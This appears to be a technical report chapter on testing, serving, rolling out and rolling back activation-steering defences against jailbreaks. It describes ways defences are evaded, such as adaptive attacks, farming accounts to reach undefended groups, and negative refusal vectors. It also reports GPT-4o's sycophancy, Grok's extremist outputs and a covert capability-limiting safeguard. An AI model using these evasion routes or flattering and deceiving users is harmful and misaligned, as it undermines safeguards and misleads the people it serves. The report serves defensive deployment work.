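The provider should run every test both with and without steering, using the same system prompt, gate and settings as the live service. The limits below are suggestions, and the provider should set its own before testing, because a deadline makes it tempting to excuse a bad result.

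| Test | What to run | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reported attack | The original attack, repeated many times | Attack success stays above the agreed limit, or the model produces broken text instead of refusing |
| 2. Unseen variants | Rewritten attacks that played no part in building the vector or gate | Attack success is much higher than on the original |
| 3. Other attack types | At least 20 different jailbreaks, each combined with many harmful requests | Any type succeeds clearly more often than without steering |
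| 4. Plainly harmful requests | Several hundred requests from every prohibited category | More than one or two requests that the model used to refuse now get harmful answers |
| 5. Harmless requests that look harmful | Legitimate requests on the same topic as the attack and from fields such as medicine and malware analysis | Refusals rise by more than 2 percentage points overall or 5 in any one field |
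| 6. General ability | Mathematics, general knowledge and the tasks users most often bring, with people checking a sample | Scores fall by more than they vary between unsteered runs, or invented facts become more common |
| 7. Long conversations | Conversations of 10 to 20 turns, some with a late attack and some that return to harmless topics after a refusal | Repetition or needless refusals increase faster than without steering, or late attacks succeed more often |

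For a refusal vector, the fifth test is the most likely to fail, so the provider should check it as soon as the first two pass. For a compliance vector, the first two tests should use the harmless requests that the model ought to answer, and the third test matters most.

Small tests can give false reassurance. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%, since at that rate all 100 would fail about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Combining a few jailbreaks with many requests also helps less than one might expect from the number of combinations. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 combinations contained only 25 jailbreaks, so the results are better evidence about those jailbreaks than about new ones.

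Comparing answers to the same requests with and without steering makes a small sample more informative. Suppose that, with steering, eight of 100 answers change from safe to harmful and one changes from harmful to safe. If steering made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of at least eight of the nine being from safe to harmful would be 10/512, or about 2%, which is low enough to justify stopping a release.

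Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Running 2,500 attacks with and without steering, at 300 tokens per answer, produces 1.5 million tokens. A test system that generates 2,000 tokens per second would need about 12 minutes, and the seven tests can run in parallel on separate machines. Checking the automated judge's verdicts and reading the sampled answers will probably take longer. A provider that prepares the test requests and unsteered results in advance can spend most of its time on this review.

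If a test fails, the provider can lower the steering strength, tighten the gate or block the attack with a filter instead. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and retesting whenever the vector, its layers or its strength changes. The provider should also retest after changing the gate's threshold, since even a small change can start steering responses to a new group of legitimate users.

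## Running steering in a serving system

Researchers usually test a steering vector on one request at a time, or on a batch where every request gets the same steering. A live service mixes requests that need steering with many more that don't. Engineers have also optimised its serving engine for speed, often in ways that make the activations harder to access.

### Many users in one batch

A graphics processor (GPU) works most efficiently on many tokens at once, so the serving engine combines tokens from different users into a batch. It processes each user's prompt before writing that user's answer. *CoRun* (2026), a paper on reproducible serving, explains that each active request contributes one token per step while the engine is writing.

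At any layer, the batch is a table with one row of activations per token. Steering therefore needs a separate strength for each row i:

h'ᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢv

Here αᵢ is the tested strength for tokens that need steering and zero for all others. Suppose the museum's assistant is handling three requests. One visitor has just asked about the lift, and the prompt's six tokens fill rows 1 to 6. The assistant is partway through answering a second visitor's question about opening hours, which takes up row 7. A third visitor has triggered the gate with a story about the bronze owl. That request takes up row 8, so only α₈ should be above zero.

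At the next step, the lift question contributes one token instead of six, and the suspect request moves up to row 3. Software that kept steering row 8 would miss the suspect request, and if more visitors had arrived, it might make the model refuse one of them. Tests that send one request at a time can't reveal this error, so a provider should also run mixed batches and check that only the intended answers change.

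### Three tools for vLLM

vLLM is a popular open-source serving engine. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, a presentation of IBM's work, list activation steering among the things the standard version can't do. Several open-source tools add it.

One is *vLLM-lens*, which Alan Cooney developed and the UK government publishes. According to its documentation, it works like this:

1. The caller attaches a steering vector to the request, along with the layers, the scale (α) and, if needed, the token positions.
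2. The plug-in intercepts the request and sends the vector to the workers, the programs that run the model, usually one per GPU. It also installs hooks, functions that run when the model reaches a chosen layer.
3. At each step, the hook looks up where each request's tokens begin in the batch and which request they belong to.
4. It adds the scaled vector to the rows of the request that asked for steering and leaves the other rows alone.

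Each request carries its own steering settings, so one batch can contain both steered and unsteered requests. The plug-in can also return activations, so a provider could use two calls to decide whether to steer a request. The first would process the prompt, generate a single token and return the activations for a probe to score. The second would generate the answer with or without the vector, depending on the score. This would add a short delay, and the engine would have to process the prompt twice unless it had kept the results of the first pass.

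vLLM Hook, from IBM, keeps the steering method, strength, layers and location of the vector in a configuration file, though individual requests can override them. This suits a provider that wants one tested setting for a whole service. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, also make the case for using it in an emergency. They argue that taking a model out of service to retrain it would cause "catastrophic disruption to dependent users", so providers need a way to patch models while they run.

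*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) takes a third approach and wraps the model's layers when the engine loads the model. It can restrict steering to particular tokens, positions or stages, such as the writing stage. It can also apply several vectors at once, with a rule for adding them or choosing between them when more than one applies at the same position. A provider with one vector against a jailbreak and another against over-refusal would need such a rule.

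### What steering costs in speed

Xu and colleagues report that EasySteer is between 10.8 times (pyreft) and 22.3 times (repeng) faster than existing frameworks. Both pyreft and repeng run on the Transformers library with fixed batch sizes, so much of the gain probably comes from vLLM, the engine EasySteer runs on. A provider that already uses vLLM needs to know how much steering slows it down. The table gives the loss in tokens per second, calculated from the paper's measurements.

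| Steering | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 10.3% | 4.2% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| One vector, all 28 layers | 12.3% | 6.5% | 21.3% | 16.2% |
| Three vectors, all 28 layers | 18.9% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 23.0% |

These results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one GPU. The steering vectors contained only zeros, so the answers were the same length with and without steering. On a larger model the loss would probably be a smaller percentage, because the rest of the computation takes longer.

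IBM's tool seems to add less delay. In Ko and Chen's demonstration on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, a run took 2.67 seconds without steering and 2.71 seconds with it, an increase of 1.5%. The same steering took 25.1 seconds in the Transformers library. However, one demonstration is weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a service under heavy load, and both tests used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

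### A small vector and a lot of engineering

At two bytes per number, a steering vector for one layer of a model with 8,192 numbers per activation takes up about 16 kilobytes. Separate vectors for 80 layers would take up about 1.3 megabytes. A model of this width might have 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision.

The added computation is just as small. Scaling the vector and adding it to one token's activation takes about 16,000 operations, while running the token through the whole model takes roughly 140 billion. In *On representation steering*, Wu (2025) estimates that, for a model with seven billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, a vector adds about 0.0002% to the computation for each token and a 50-token instruction adds about 0.03%. Wu considers both negligible but notes that the vector takes extra work to integrate, which favours the instruction.

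Xu and colleagues measured slowdowns many thousands of times larger than these estimates, so most of the slowdown must come from starting extra operations and keeping track of rows. Some methods do need substantial memory, however. In this model, AlphaSteer's matrix would contain 8,192 × 8,192 numbers, or about 134 megabytes per steered layer.

Maintaining the steering code can also take work after the emergency is over. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, by vLLM's developers, describes how heavy patches to the engine become a maintenance burden as its internals change and often require switching off other features. A provider would do better to install and test a steering tool before it needs one.

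### Stale caches

While a model processes text, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token, so that attention can use them later without recomputing them. Serving engines can share these numbers between requests that begin with the same text, a technique called prefix caching. Every conversation with the museum's assistant begins with the same system prompt, so the engine can process the prompt once and reuse its keys and values.

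The vLLM forum thread *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?* explains that vLLM reuses stored results when the start of a prompt exactly matches an earlier one. Another thread, *Customize prefix caching*, describes the mechanism as designed around token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens. Because a steering setting isn't a token, we can infer that the engine could keep using unsteered results for a system prompt after a provider turns on a vector that also steers the prompt, or steered results after a rollback.

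Old cache entries could affect the model's answer. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that influences later tokens by changing the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. Cheng and colleagues found that much of a refusal vector's effect travels through the content that attention carries between tokens. Neither study measured how much a stale cached system prompt would weaken a jailbreak defence.

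Steering only the answer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the answer becomes part of the prompt at the user's next turn. The provider can clear the cache whenever it changes the vector, or include the steering version in the key that the engine uses to look up stored results. Clearing is simpler but temporarily slows the service, because the engine has to recompute results it would otherwise have read from the cache. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that most of the agent applications it tested had cache hit rates between 41% and 91% when traffic was light. A provider that clears the cache at a busy hour could overload its service.

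### Split models and recorded operations

Large models run on several GPUs. In one common arrangement, tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer. The GPUs add up their partial results, so each ends up with an identical copy of the full activation. vLLM-lens therefore applies steering on every GPU but reads activations from only one.

Mistakes here could be hard to spot. If only one of four GPUs added the vector, the next layer would combine steered and unsteered results. If all four added it before summing their partial results, the total added would be 4αv, which could turn a safe strength into one that ruins the text. These examples are inferred from how the arrangement works. Xu and colleagues used a single GPU, so their measurements don't cover multi-GPU setups.

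CUDA graphs create another difficulty. Each token requires many short GPU operations, and starting them one by one is slow, so engines record the whole sequence of operations once as a CUDA graph and replay it. According to *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), the operations, data shapes and memory addresses must stay fixed between replays, and only the stored values may change.

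An ordinary hook isn't part of the recording. Ko and colleagues note that such hooks run only in eager mode, in which the engine starts each operation separately. *Foundry* (2026) reports that decoding is noticeably slower without the recordings. *CoRun* adds that engines commonly replay recordings while writing answers but process prompts in eager mode. A badly installed hook could therefore steer the prompt but not the answer, without any error message.

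Version 1 of vLLM Hook builds the steering operation into the recording by default. One way to do this is to perform the addition for every token and keep the strengths αᵢ at a fixed place in memory, so that the provider can change a strength, or set it to zero, without making a new recording.

### Draft models and precision

Many services speed up writing with a draft model, a smaller model that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check. Under the usual sampling method, *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) gives the probability that the main model accepts a guess as

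acceptance = 1 − TV(p, q)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Suppose an answer to a jailbreak can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The draft model gives these 90% and 10%, and the main model 85% and 15%. TV is 0.05, so the main model accepts 95% of guesses. If steering changes the main model's figures to 10% and 90%, TV rises to 0.8 and acceptance falls to 20%.

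This sampling method reproduces the main model's probabilities exactly, so the defence should still work, though more slowly, as long as the engine also steers the main model while checking the draft model's guesses. The delay is probably brief for refusals, because the draft model will also predict a refusal once "Sorry" appears. A vector that changes the style or content of whole answers could slow every answer. *Steering Pretrained Drafters during Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes fixed steering as largely unexplored in this setting, so the provider would have to measure the effect itself.

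Numerical differences can also undermine earlier tests. vLLM's developers mention small mismatches between vLLM's activations and those of the Transformers library for the same model. A steering vector would probably still work despite them, but a gate might not if many legitimate requests fall close to its threshold. EasySteer avoids the mismatch by recording activations in vLLM.

Rounding can also erase small changes made by steering. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16, a common two-byte format, can represent only even integers, so adding 0.5 to 300 leaves it at 300. Few numbers in an activation are likely to be that large, but more compact formats round more coarsely. If the live service uses a different number format from the test system, the provider should repeat the tests for attack success and over-refusal.

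### Who can use steering

A company that hosts downloaded weights can steer the model just as a provider can. A customer who only sends and receives text cannot, unless the host accepts steering vectors with requests, as vLLM-lens does. This option should be limited to internal systems. On a public service, a user could weaken the model's safeguards by submitting a refusal vector with a negative scale, so the host should remove steering settings from incoming requests.

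The developer of a downloadable model can publish a steering vector with its settings, and IBM intends vLLM Hook's configuration files to be shared. But the developer can't force the update on copies already in use.

### Steering in live products

Claude Fable 5 is the closest to a documented case of a leading provider using steering. At its launch on 9 June, its system card described a safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier models. When the safeguard detected such work, it would make the model less effective "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", without telling the user (quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

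Because of the words "such as", we can't tell whether Anthropic used steering vectors or one of the other methods. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers objected to the safeguard within hours, and that Anthropic apologised and promised to make it visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as revised on 11 June, describes a replacement that passes these requests to an Opus model. It says the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which is compatible with steering but doesn't confirm it. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, although Anthropic says the version it launched caused no increase in apparent distress.

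The same card does document steering in pre-release tests, where Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated or graded. The probes that Anthropic and Google run in live products only read activations. More recent safeguards and fixes, where the companies describe them, also use methods other than steering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, describes safeguards that prevent the model from performing certain high-risk tasks, and OpenAI's November fix in Codex added instructions. There is therefore still no public evidence that steering works as an emergency measure in a frontier product.

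The Fable 5 dispute was also about secrecy, which matters here because users can't see steering happen. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives one argument for secrecy, which is that automated jailbreak searches learn from each visible block but learn much less from a slightly worse answer. But legitimate users can't report a false alarm they never notice, so the provider loses the complaints it needs to improve its gate. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* adds that the hidden safeguard plausibly broke a commitment in Claude's constitution that the model should make clear where it is not helping fully.

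This objection applies mainly to vectors that make the model leave out risky details rather than refuse openly. The service should tell the user when a safeguard has changed the answer.

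## Staged release, A/B testing and rollback

A change can pass every offline test and still fail with real users, who ask for things that no test set contains. Releasing it in stages limits how many people a failure affects. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to releasing software step by step, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1%. A rate that low is easy to overlook, so the provider has to measure the old and new versions separately.

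### From copied traffic to every user

The provider gives the whole configuration a version number. The configuration includes the steering vector and the settings stored with it, the gate, document store, filters and serving software. Changing any of these creates a new version, and the old one stays available. The log entry for each answer records which version produced it. The provider releases a change or rolls it back by directing traffic to a different version.

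Before any user depends on the new version, it processes copies of live requests. The live version answers the user, and the software records the new version's answer without showing it. Google calls this teeing, and AI companies often call it shadow deployment. The 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* came from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, so it shows how often the system would have refused. Because both versions receive the same requests, the provider can list those that only the new version refuses and have people read them.

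Copied traffic has limits, especially for a chatbot. A user's second message responds to the live answer, so the provider can't test how a conversation with the new version would develop. Users also can't complain about answers they don't see. If the assistant can send emails or make purchases, the provider has to disable those tools in the copy, or the same email or purchase might go through twice. Google adds that a cache shared by the two versions can make the new one look faster than it is.

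The provider next applies the steering to a small share of live traffic, then increases that share in stages. The shares and limits below are suggestions for a service with about a million conversations a day.

| Stage | Who gets the change | What to check | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied traffic | Nobody sees the answers | Requests that only the new version refuses, broken text, delay | The new version refuses more than 2 in 1,000 legitimate requests that the old one answers |
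| First live share | 1% of users for an hour or two | Crashes, empty or repetitive answers, delay | Any of these is clearly more common than in the control group |
| Wider trial | 5% of users for about a day | Unwanted refusals, rephrased questions, complaints | Unwanted refusals rise by more than 0.2 percentage points |
| Half of users | 50% for a day or more | The same measures for each language, field of work and major customer | Any one group is much worse off |
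| Everyone | 100% | The same measures, plus daily replays of known attacks | Refusals rise or a known attack works again |

Google recommends starting with the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and adding subtler measures as the test group grows. It also strongly advises testing only one release at a time. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three overlapping changes that caused trouble for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in early 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, on 26 March it introduced a caching bug, and on 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to write less. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic could hardly distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

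### Assigning users to groups

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old version (the control group) or the new one and compares the results. Assigning each request at random instead works badly for a jailbreak defence. If half of all requests go to the undefended version, an attacker only has to resend a request a few times to reach it.

Assigning versions by request also distorts the comparison. The model's answer depends on earlier turns of the conversation, so a refusal from the new version can make the old version more likely to refuse at the next turn. The control group would then show some side effects of a change it isn't supposed to receive. Google describes the same problem in ordinary software, where one version's response can alter the next request the client sends to the other.

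Assigning versions by conversation avoids this mixing. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) tested software agents this way, so a user who reopened a conversation got the same version as before but could get the other version in a new one. That is acceptable when comparing writing styles, but it lets an attacker escape a jailbreak defence by starting a new conversation. For such a defence, the provider should assign versions by user wherever people have accounts.

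A simple way to do this is to use a fixed formula to convert each account number and the test name into a number from 0 to 99. Accounts whose result is below 5 get the new version. To widen the release to 25%, the provider raises the limit to 25, and the first users keep the new version.

Even this is imperfect, because one person may have several accounts or devices. Coey and Bailey point out in *People and Cookies* that such a person can be partly in both groups, which complicates the analysis.

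### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose the old version wrongly refuses 2.0% of conversations, and the provider wants to know whether steering has raised this to 2.2%. At 5% significance, the test reports a difference by chance in 5% of cases where there is none. At 80% power, it detects a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. The number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

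n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.022,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0215) / 0.002² ≈ 80,600

On a service with a million conversations a day, 5% of users produce 50,000, so a test comparing two groups that each contain 5% of users would need 1.6 days. If the remaining 95% serve as the control group instead, the test needs only about 44,200 conversations with the new version, which takes 21 hours. A museum with 2,000 conversations a day would need 81 days, even if it split them evenly between the two versions. In a single day, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be to about 4.2%, roughly double the starting rate.

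Now suppose a jailbreak succeeds once in 100,000 conversations and the provider wants to know whether steering has halved this rate. Here p₁ = 0.00001 and p₂ = 0.000005, so

n = 7.84 × 0.000015 / 0.000005² ≈ 4.7 million

With 50,000 conversations a day in each group, this would take 94 days. Even then, the provider would be comparing about 47 successful attacks with about 24.

Both figures assume that each conversation is classified correctly. If an automated judge mistakes one ordinary conversation in 10,000 for a successful attack, false reports outnumber real ones by ten to one in the control group. The apparent rate then falls only from 11 to 10.5 per 100,000, and the test needs about 67 million conversations per group. Some attackers will also try more often after a refusal and others will give up, so a count of attacks may change for reasons other than how well the defence works.

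Replayed attacks avoid most of this because every attempt is an attack. If a jailbreak works in 60% of attempts without steering and 30% with it, the same formula gives about 40 attempts per group. Live tests are therefore useful for measuring unwanted refusals, complaints, delay and crashes, while the provider should measure attack success by replaying known attacks and paying testers to find new ones. Anthropic did this for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measuring the refusal rate on live traffic and resistance to jailbreaks with hired testers.

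A small live trial can still detect large effects. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a new version of a customer service assistant, which its developers tested on replayed conversations and then on live users at the 5% stage of its release. With 1,328 users in the control group and 1,346 using the new version, the share of answers offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The share of users who solved their problem without help rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the uncertainty range extended from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise, so that improvement may have been due to chance.

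The formula also treats conversations as independent, although conversations with the same person tend to be alike. A security engineer who gets ten refusals in an afternoon provides much less information about other users than ten engineers who get one each. If each user has m conversations and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the required number of conversations grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, which raises the requirement from 80,600 to about 145,000.

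### Checking results early

During an emergency, the team will check the results every few minutes and want to act as soon as the new version looks worse. But an ordinary significance test allows for only one check, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Even when the versions are identical, the measured difference fluctuates randomly, so each additional check increases the risk of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, the risk of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the risk approaches 100% if the test runs indefinitely with continuous checking.

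Developers at Netflix had been checking ordinary tests repeatedly. To measure how often this raises false alarms, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, ran 100 simulations with no difference between versions, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations. The paper's sequential test, which allows for continuous checking, raised none.

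One kind of sequential test works like a series of fair bets. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the provider counts each user's first unwanted refusal. The provider starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 for each refusal in the steered group and by 0.8 for each one in the control group. If steering makes no difference, each refusal is equally likely to come from either group, so the average factor is 1 and the score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%, however often the provider checks it. If 60% of the refusals come from the steered group, the score typically reaches 20 after about 150 refusals.

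Counting only one refusal per user discards data, but it avoids the problem of similar conversations from the same user. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) gives a sequential test that uses all of a user's results and accounts for their similarity.

The Netflix method also has a rule for ending a test when nothing seems wrong. The developer chooses a difference too small to matter, and the test stops once the data rule out anything larger. A jailbreak defence will usually cause a few extra refusals, so its provider could use one limit, such as a rise of 0.2 percentage points, to decide both when to widen the release and when to roll back. The provider widens the release if the whole uncertainty range is below the limit (for example, −0.05 to 0.15) and rolls back if the whole range is above it (0.25 to 0.60). If the range includes the limit (0.10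 to 0.40), the trial continues up to a maximum length, and the written rules should specify what happens then.

The provider has to fix these rules, including the settings of the test, before the trial begins. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), which applies Lindon's method to surveys, warns that choosing the settings in response to the data removes the guarantee. A sequential test is less precise than an ordinary one at the same sample size, but it can end early. In the paper's simulations with moderate effects, it often saved more than 25% of the planned sample on average.

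At Netflix, the sequential test detected a playback failure in about 11 seconds and a slower start to videos in about 65 seconds, while the old approach would have taken 30 minutes or longer. An AI provider would probably take longer to detect unwanted refusals, because they are much rarer than video starts and a person or another model has to judge them. It could realistically detect crashes and delays within minutes.

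### The control group in an emergency

Users in the control group keep the old version, including its known weakness. This is easy to justify when the update only changes the model's tone, but much harder when it blocks a jailbreak that helps people write malware, since most of the victims would be outsiders who never agreed to a test.

Attackers can also exploit the control group. If 5% of accounts remain undefended and new accounts join at random, an attacker who opens 14 accounts has a 51% chance of getting at least one undefended account (1 − 0.95¹⁴). With 45 accounts, the chance is 90%. Keeping the control group small does little to stop someone who can create many accounts. The provider can give every new account the defended version and draw the control group only from accounts that existed before the jailbreak was reported. Attackers might still buy or steal old accounts, and long-standing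 users may not behave like new ones.

If the provider has enough computing capacity, it is better to reverse the copied-traffic test. The new version answers everyone, and the old version processes a copy of some requests without showing its answers. The provider can then see which requests only the new version refuses, and no user is left on the version with the weakness. The provider could also block the reported attack for both groups with a blunt filter, then test whether steering can replace the filter with less disruption to legitimate users.

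For the most serious attacks, the provider may have to release the defence to everyone at once and compare refusals before and after. Google considers such comparisons risky because traffic changes over time for other reasons. News of a jailbreak adds to the problem by attracting people who want to try it. The defence would correctly refuse their requests, but the extra refusals would make it appear to harm legitimate users.

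The same effect can trigger an automatic rollback by mistake. *Canary Release* describes systems that withdraw a release when a business measure declines significantly. If such a system withdrew a jailbreak defence whenever refusals rose, attackers could switch the defence off by sending enough harmful requests. The trigger should count only refusals of requests that a separate check classifies as legitimate, and count each account once. Automatic rollback triggered by crashes or broken text carries less of this risk.

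When the provider relaxes a policy, only users who receive the new version are exposed, so a small first stage protects most of the service. Attackers will then look for accounts in that first group, so the provider should leave new accounts out of it.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

Good A/B results can also mislead when users like the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the model because of the users'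 response.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly users at 500 million.

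This is the clearest public example of an instruction used as a stopgap during a full rollback. OpenAI did not publish measurements of how much the instruction helped, and it still thought it had to replace the model.

A larger A/B test would probably not have stopped OpenAI from releasing the flattering model. The company measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, and a flattering model can do well on all three. Testing with more users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. These measures could also miss a weakened safeguard, because people who get a prohibited answer are unlikely to complain. A provider therefore needs checks that don't depend on users' approval, such as replaying attacks and having people read a sample of answers.

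OpenAI said that problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a release even when A/B results are good, and that it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The rollout took only two days, which left little time for users outside the test to report the fault before everyone had the new model.

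### Grok and control over prompt changes

xAI, the developer of Grok, had two incidents in 2025 in which changes to instructions did the damage. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement. Someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic, and had got round the review that xAI required for prompt changes. Users noticed the answers, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok was back to normal after a few hours. xAI promised to publish its prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

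Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other code unexpectedly restored old instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts in the same thread. xAI removed lines one at a time to find the ones responsible.

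The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies on X. The company says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, so Grok must have kept replying for at least three hours after the investigation began. It would have been safer to restore the previous version before looking for the cause.

xAI's account may also be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to say that it should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed, had never appeared in the published history. He recommended updating that history automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Publishing prompts by hand had not given the public a reliable record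 of what Grok was told.

Several controls follow from these incidents:

- A second person approves every change to a prompt, vector, gate or filter. The production system itself enforces this by loading only approved versions, so that nobody can get round it at three in the morning.
- The software checks the complete text that reaches the model after all other code has run. A check on edits to the prompt file alone would have missed the July update.
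- An automatic log records who made and approved each change, when and why, and links it to the test results. If the provider publishes its prompts, it publishes them from this log.
- The engineer on duty can restore an approved version without waiting for permission. Adding new text always requires a second person, even in an emergency.
- An emergency change expires after a few days unless someone reviews it with a wider set of tests.

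An approved change can still do harm. Anthropic instructed Claude Code to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers. The instruction passed several weeks of internal tests. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after release. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised gradual releases and a waiting period for changes that might make the model less capable. A provider facing a new jailbreak may not have even days for these steps, which is a reason to give emergency changes an expiry date and run the longer tests while the changes are live.

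### A complete rollback

Setting the steering strength to zero takes seconds, but the effects of a change can persist. A rollback is complete when the previous configuration produces every new answer, nothing left over from the withdrawn change influences those answers, and the provider knows which earlier answers the change affected.

To roll back, the provider first restores the whole previous configuration, since removing only the suspect part could leave an untested combination. It then checks the version number on every server and sends a few fixed requests to confirm that the old behaviour has returned. Rolling back a jailbreak defence makes the model vulnerable to the jailbreak again, so the provider should have a blunt filter or a lower classifier threshold ready before it begins.

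Next, the provider clears any cached results computed with steering, or makes sure that the restored version can't use them.

Open conversations are harder to fix because they contain answers written under the withdrawn change. If the museum's assistant has twice refused to say where the lift is, it may refuse a third time after the rollback because its earlier refusals are still in the conversation history. Conversations that users reopen days later can have the same problem. Anthropic's caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which was one reason the company took over a week to find the cause. The provider can remove the affected answers from the text the model receives, regenerate them or invite the user to start a new conversation. If the assistant saves notes about its users, the provider has to check those as well.

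The provider should keep the logs and mark the affected answers, because deleting the logs would destroy the evidence of what went wrong and of which users need a correction. It should exclude the marked answers from training data and from the baseline for later tests. User ratings from the same period also need care, because they could train the same faults into the next model. OpenAI believes that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy.

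Finally, the provider has to find every change that depended on the one it is withdrawing. Suppose a refusal vector made the museum's assistant too cautious, and an engineer added the instruction "Always answer questions about where things are." With the vector gone, that instruction would make the assistant more willing to reveal the bronze owl's hiding place than it was before the emergency. A gate threshold or filter adjusted while the vector was live could cause a similar problem. If each log entry lists the other changes that were live at the time, the provider can quickly find these adjustments and either reverse them or retest them with the restored version.

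## How long the change keeps working

Suppose the museum's refusal vector passes its tests and is in use for every visitor in March. By September, visitors may have found stories that get past it, the provider may have installed a new model, or a second vector, added to make the tone friendlier, may have weakened the first. Most of these problems produce no error message, so the provider has to look for them.

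### Attackers who adapt

A test on a fixed set of attacks measures how well a defence works against people who haven't adjusted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) let human and automated attackers adjust to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

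Defences that read activations have the same weakness. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites attacks by Bailey and colleagues that got past leading defences of this kind, and notes that even checking thousands of numbers per activation against their usual range can fail. TrajGuard relies on a similar check. Bailey and colleagues' attacks required access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted service don't have, but a human attacker can try new wordings on any service. Most published tests of steering use fixed attacks, though a few, such as Shen and colleagues', don't. A provider should treat results from fixed attacks as the best it can expect before attackers adjust.

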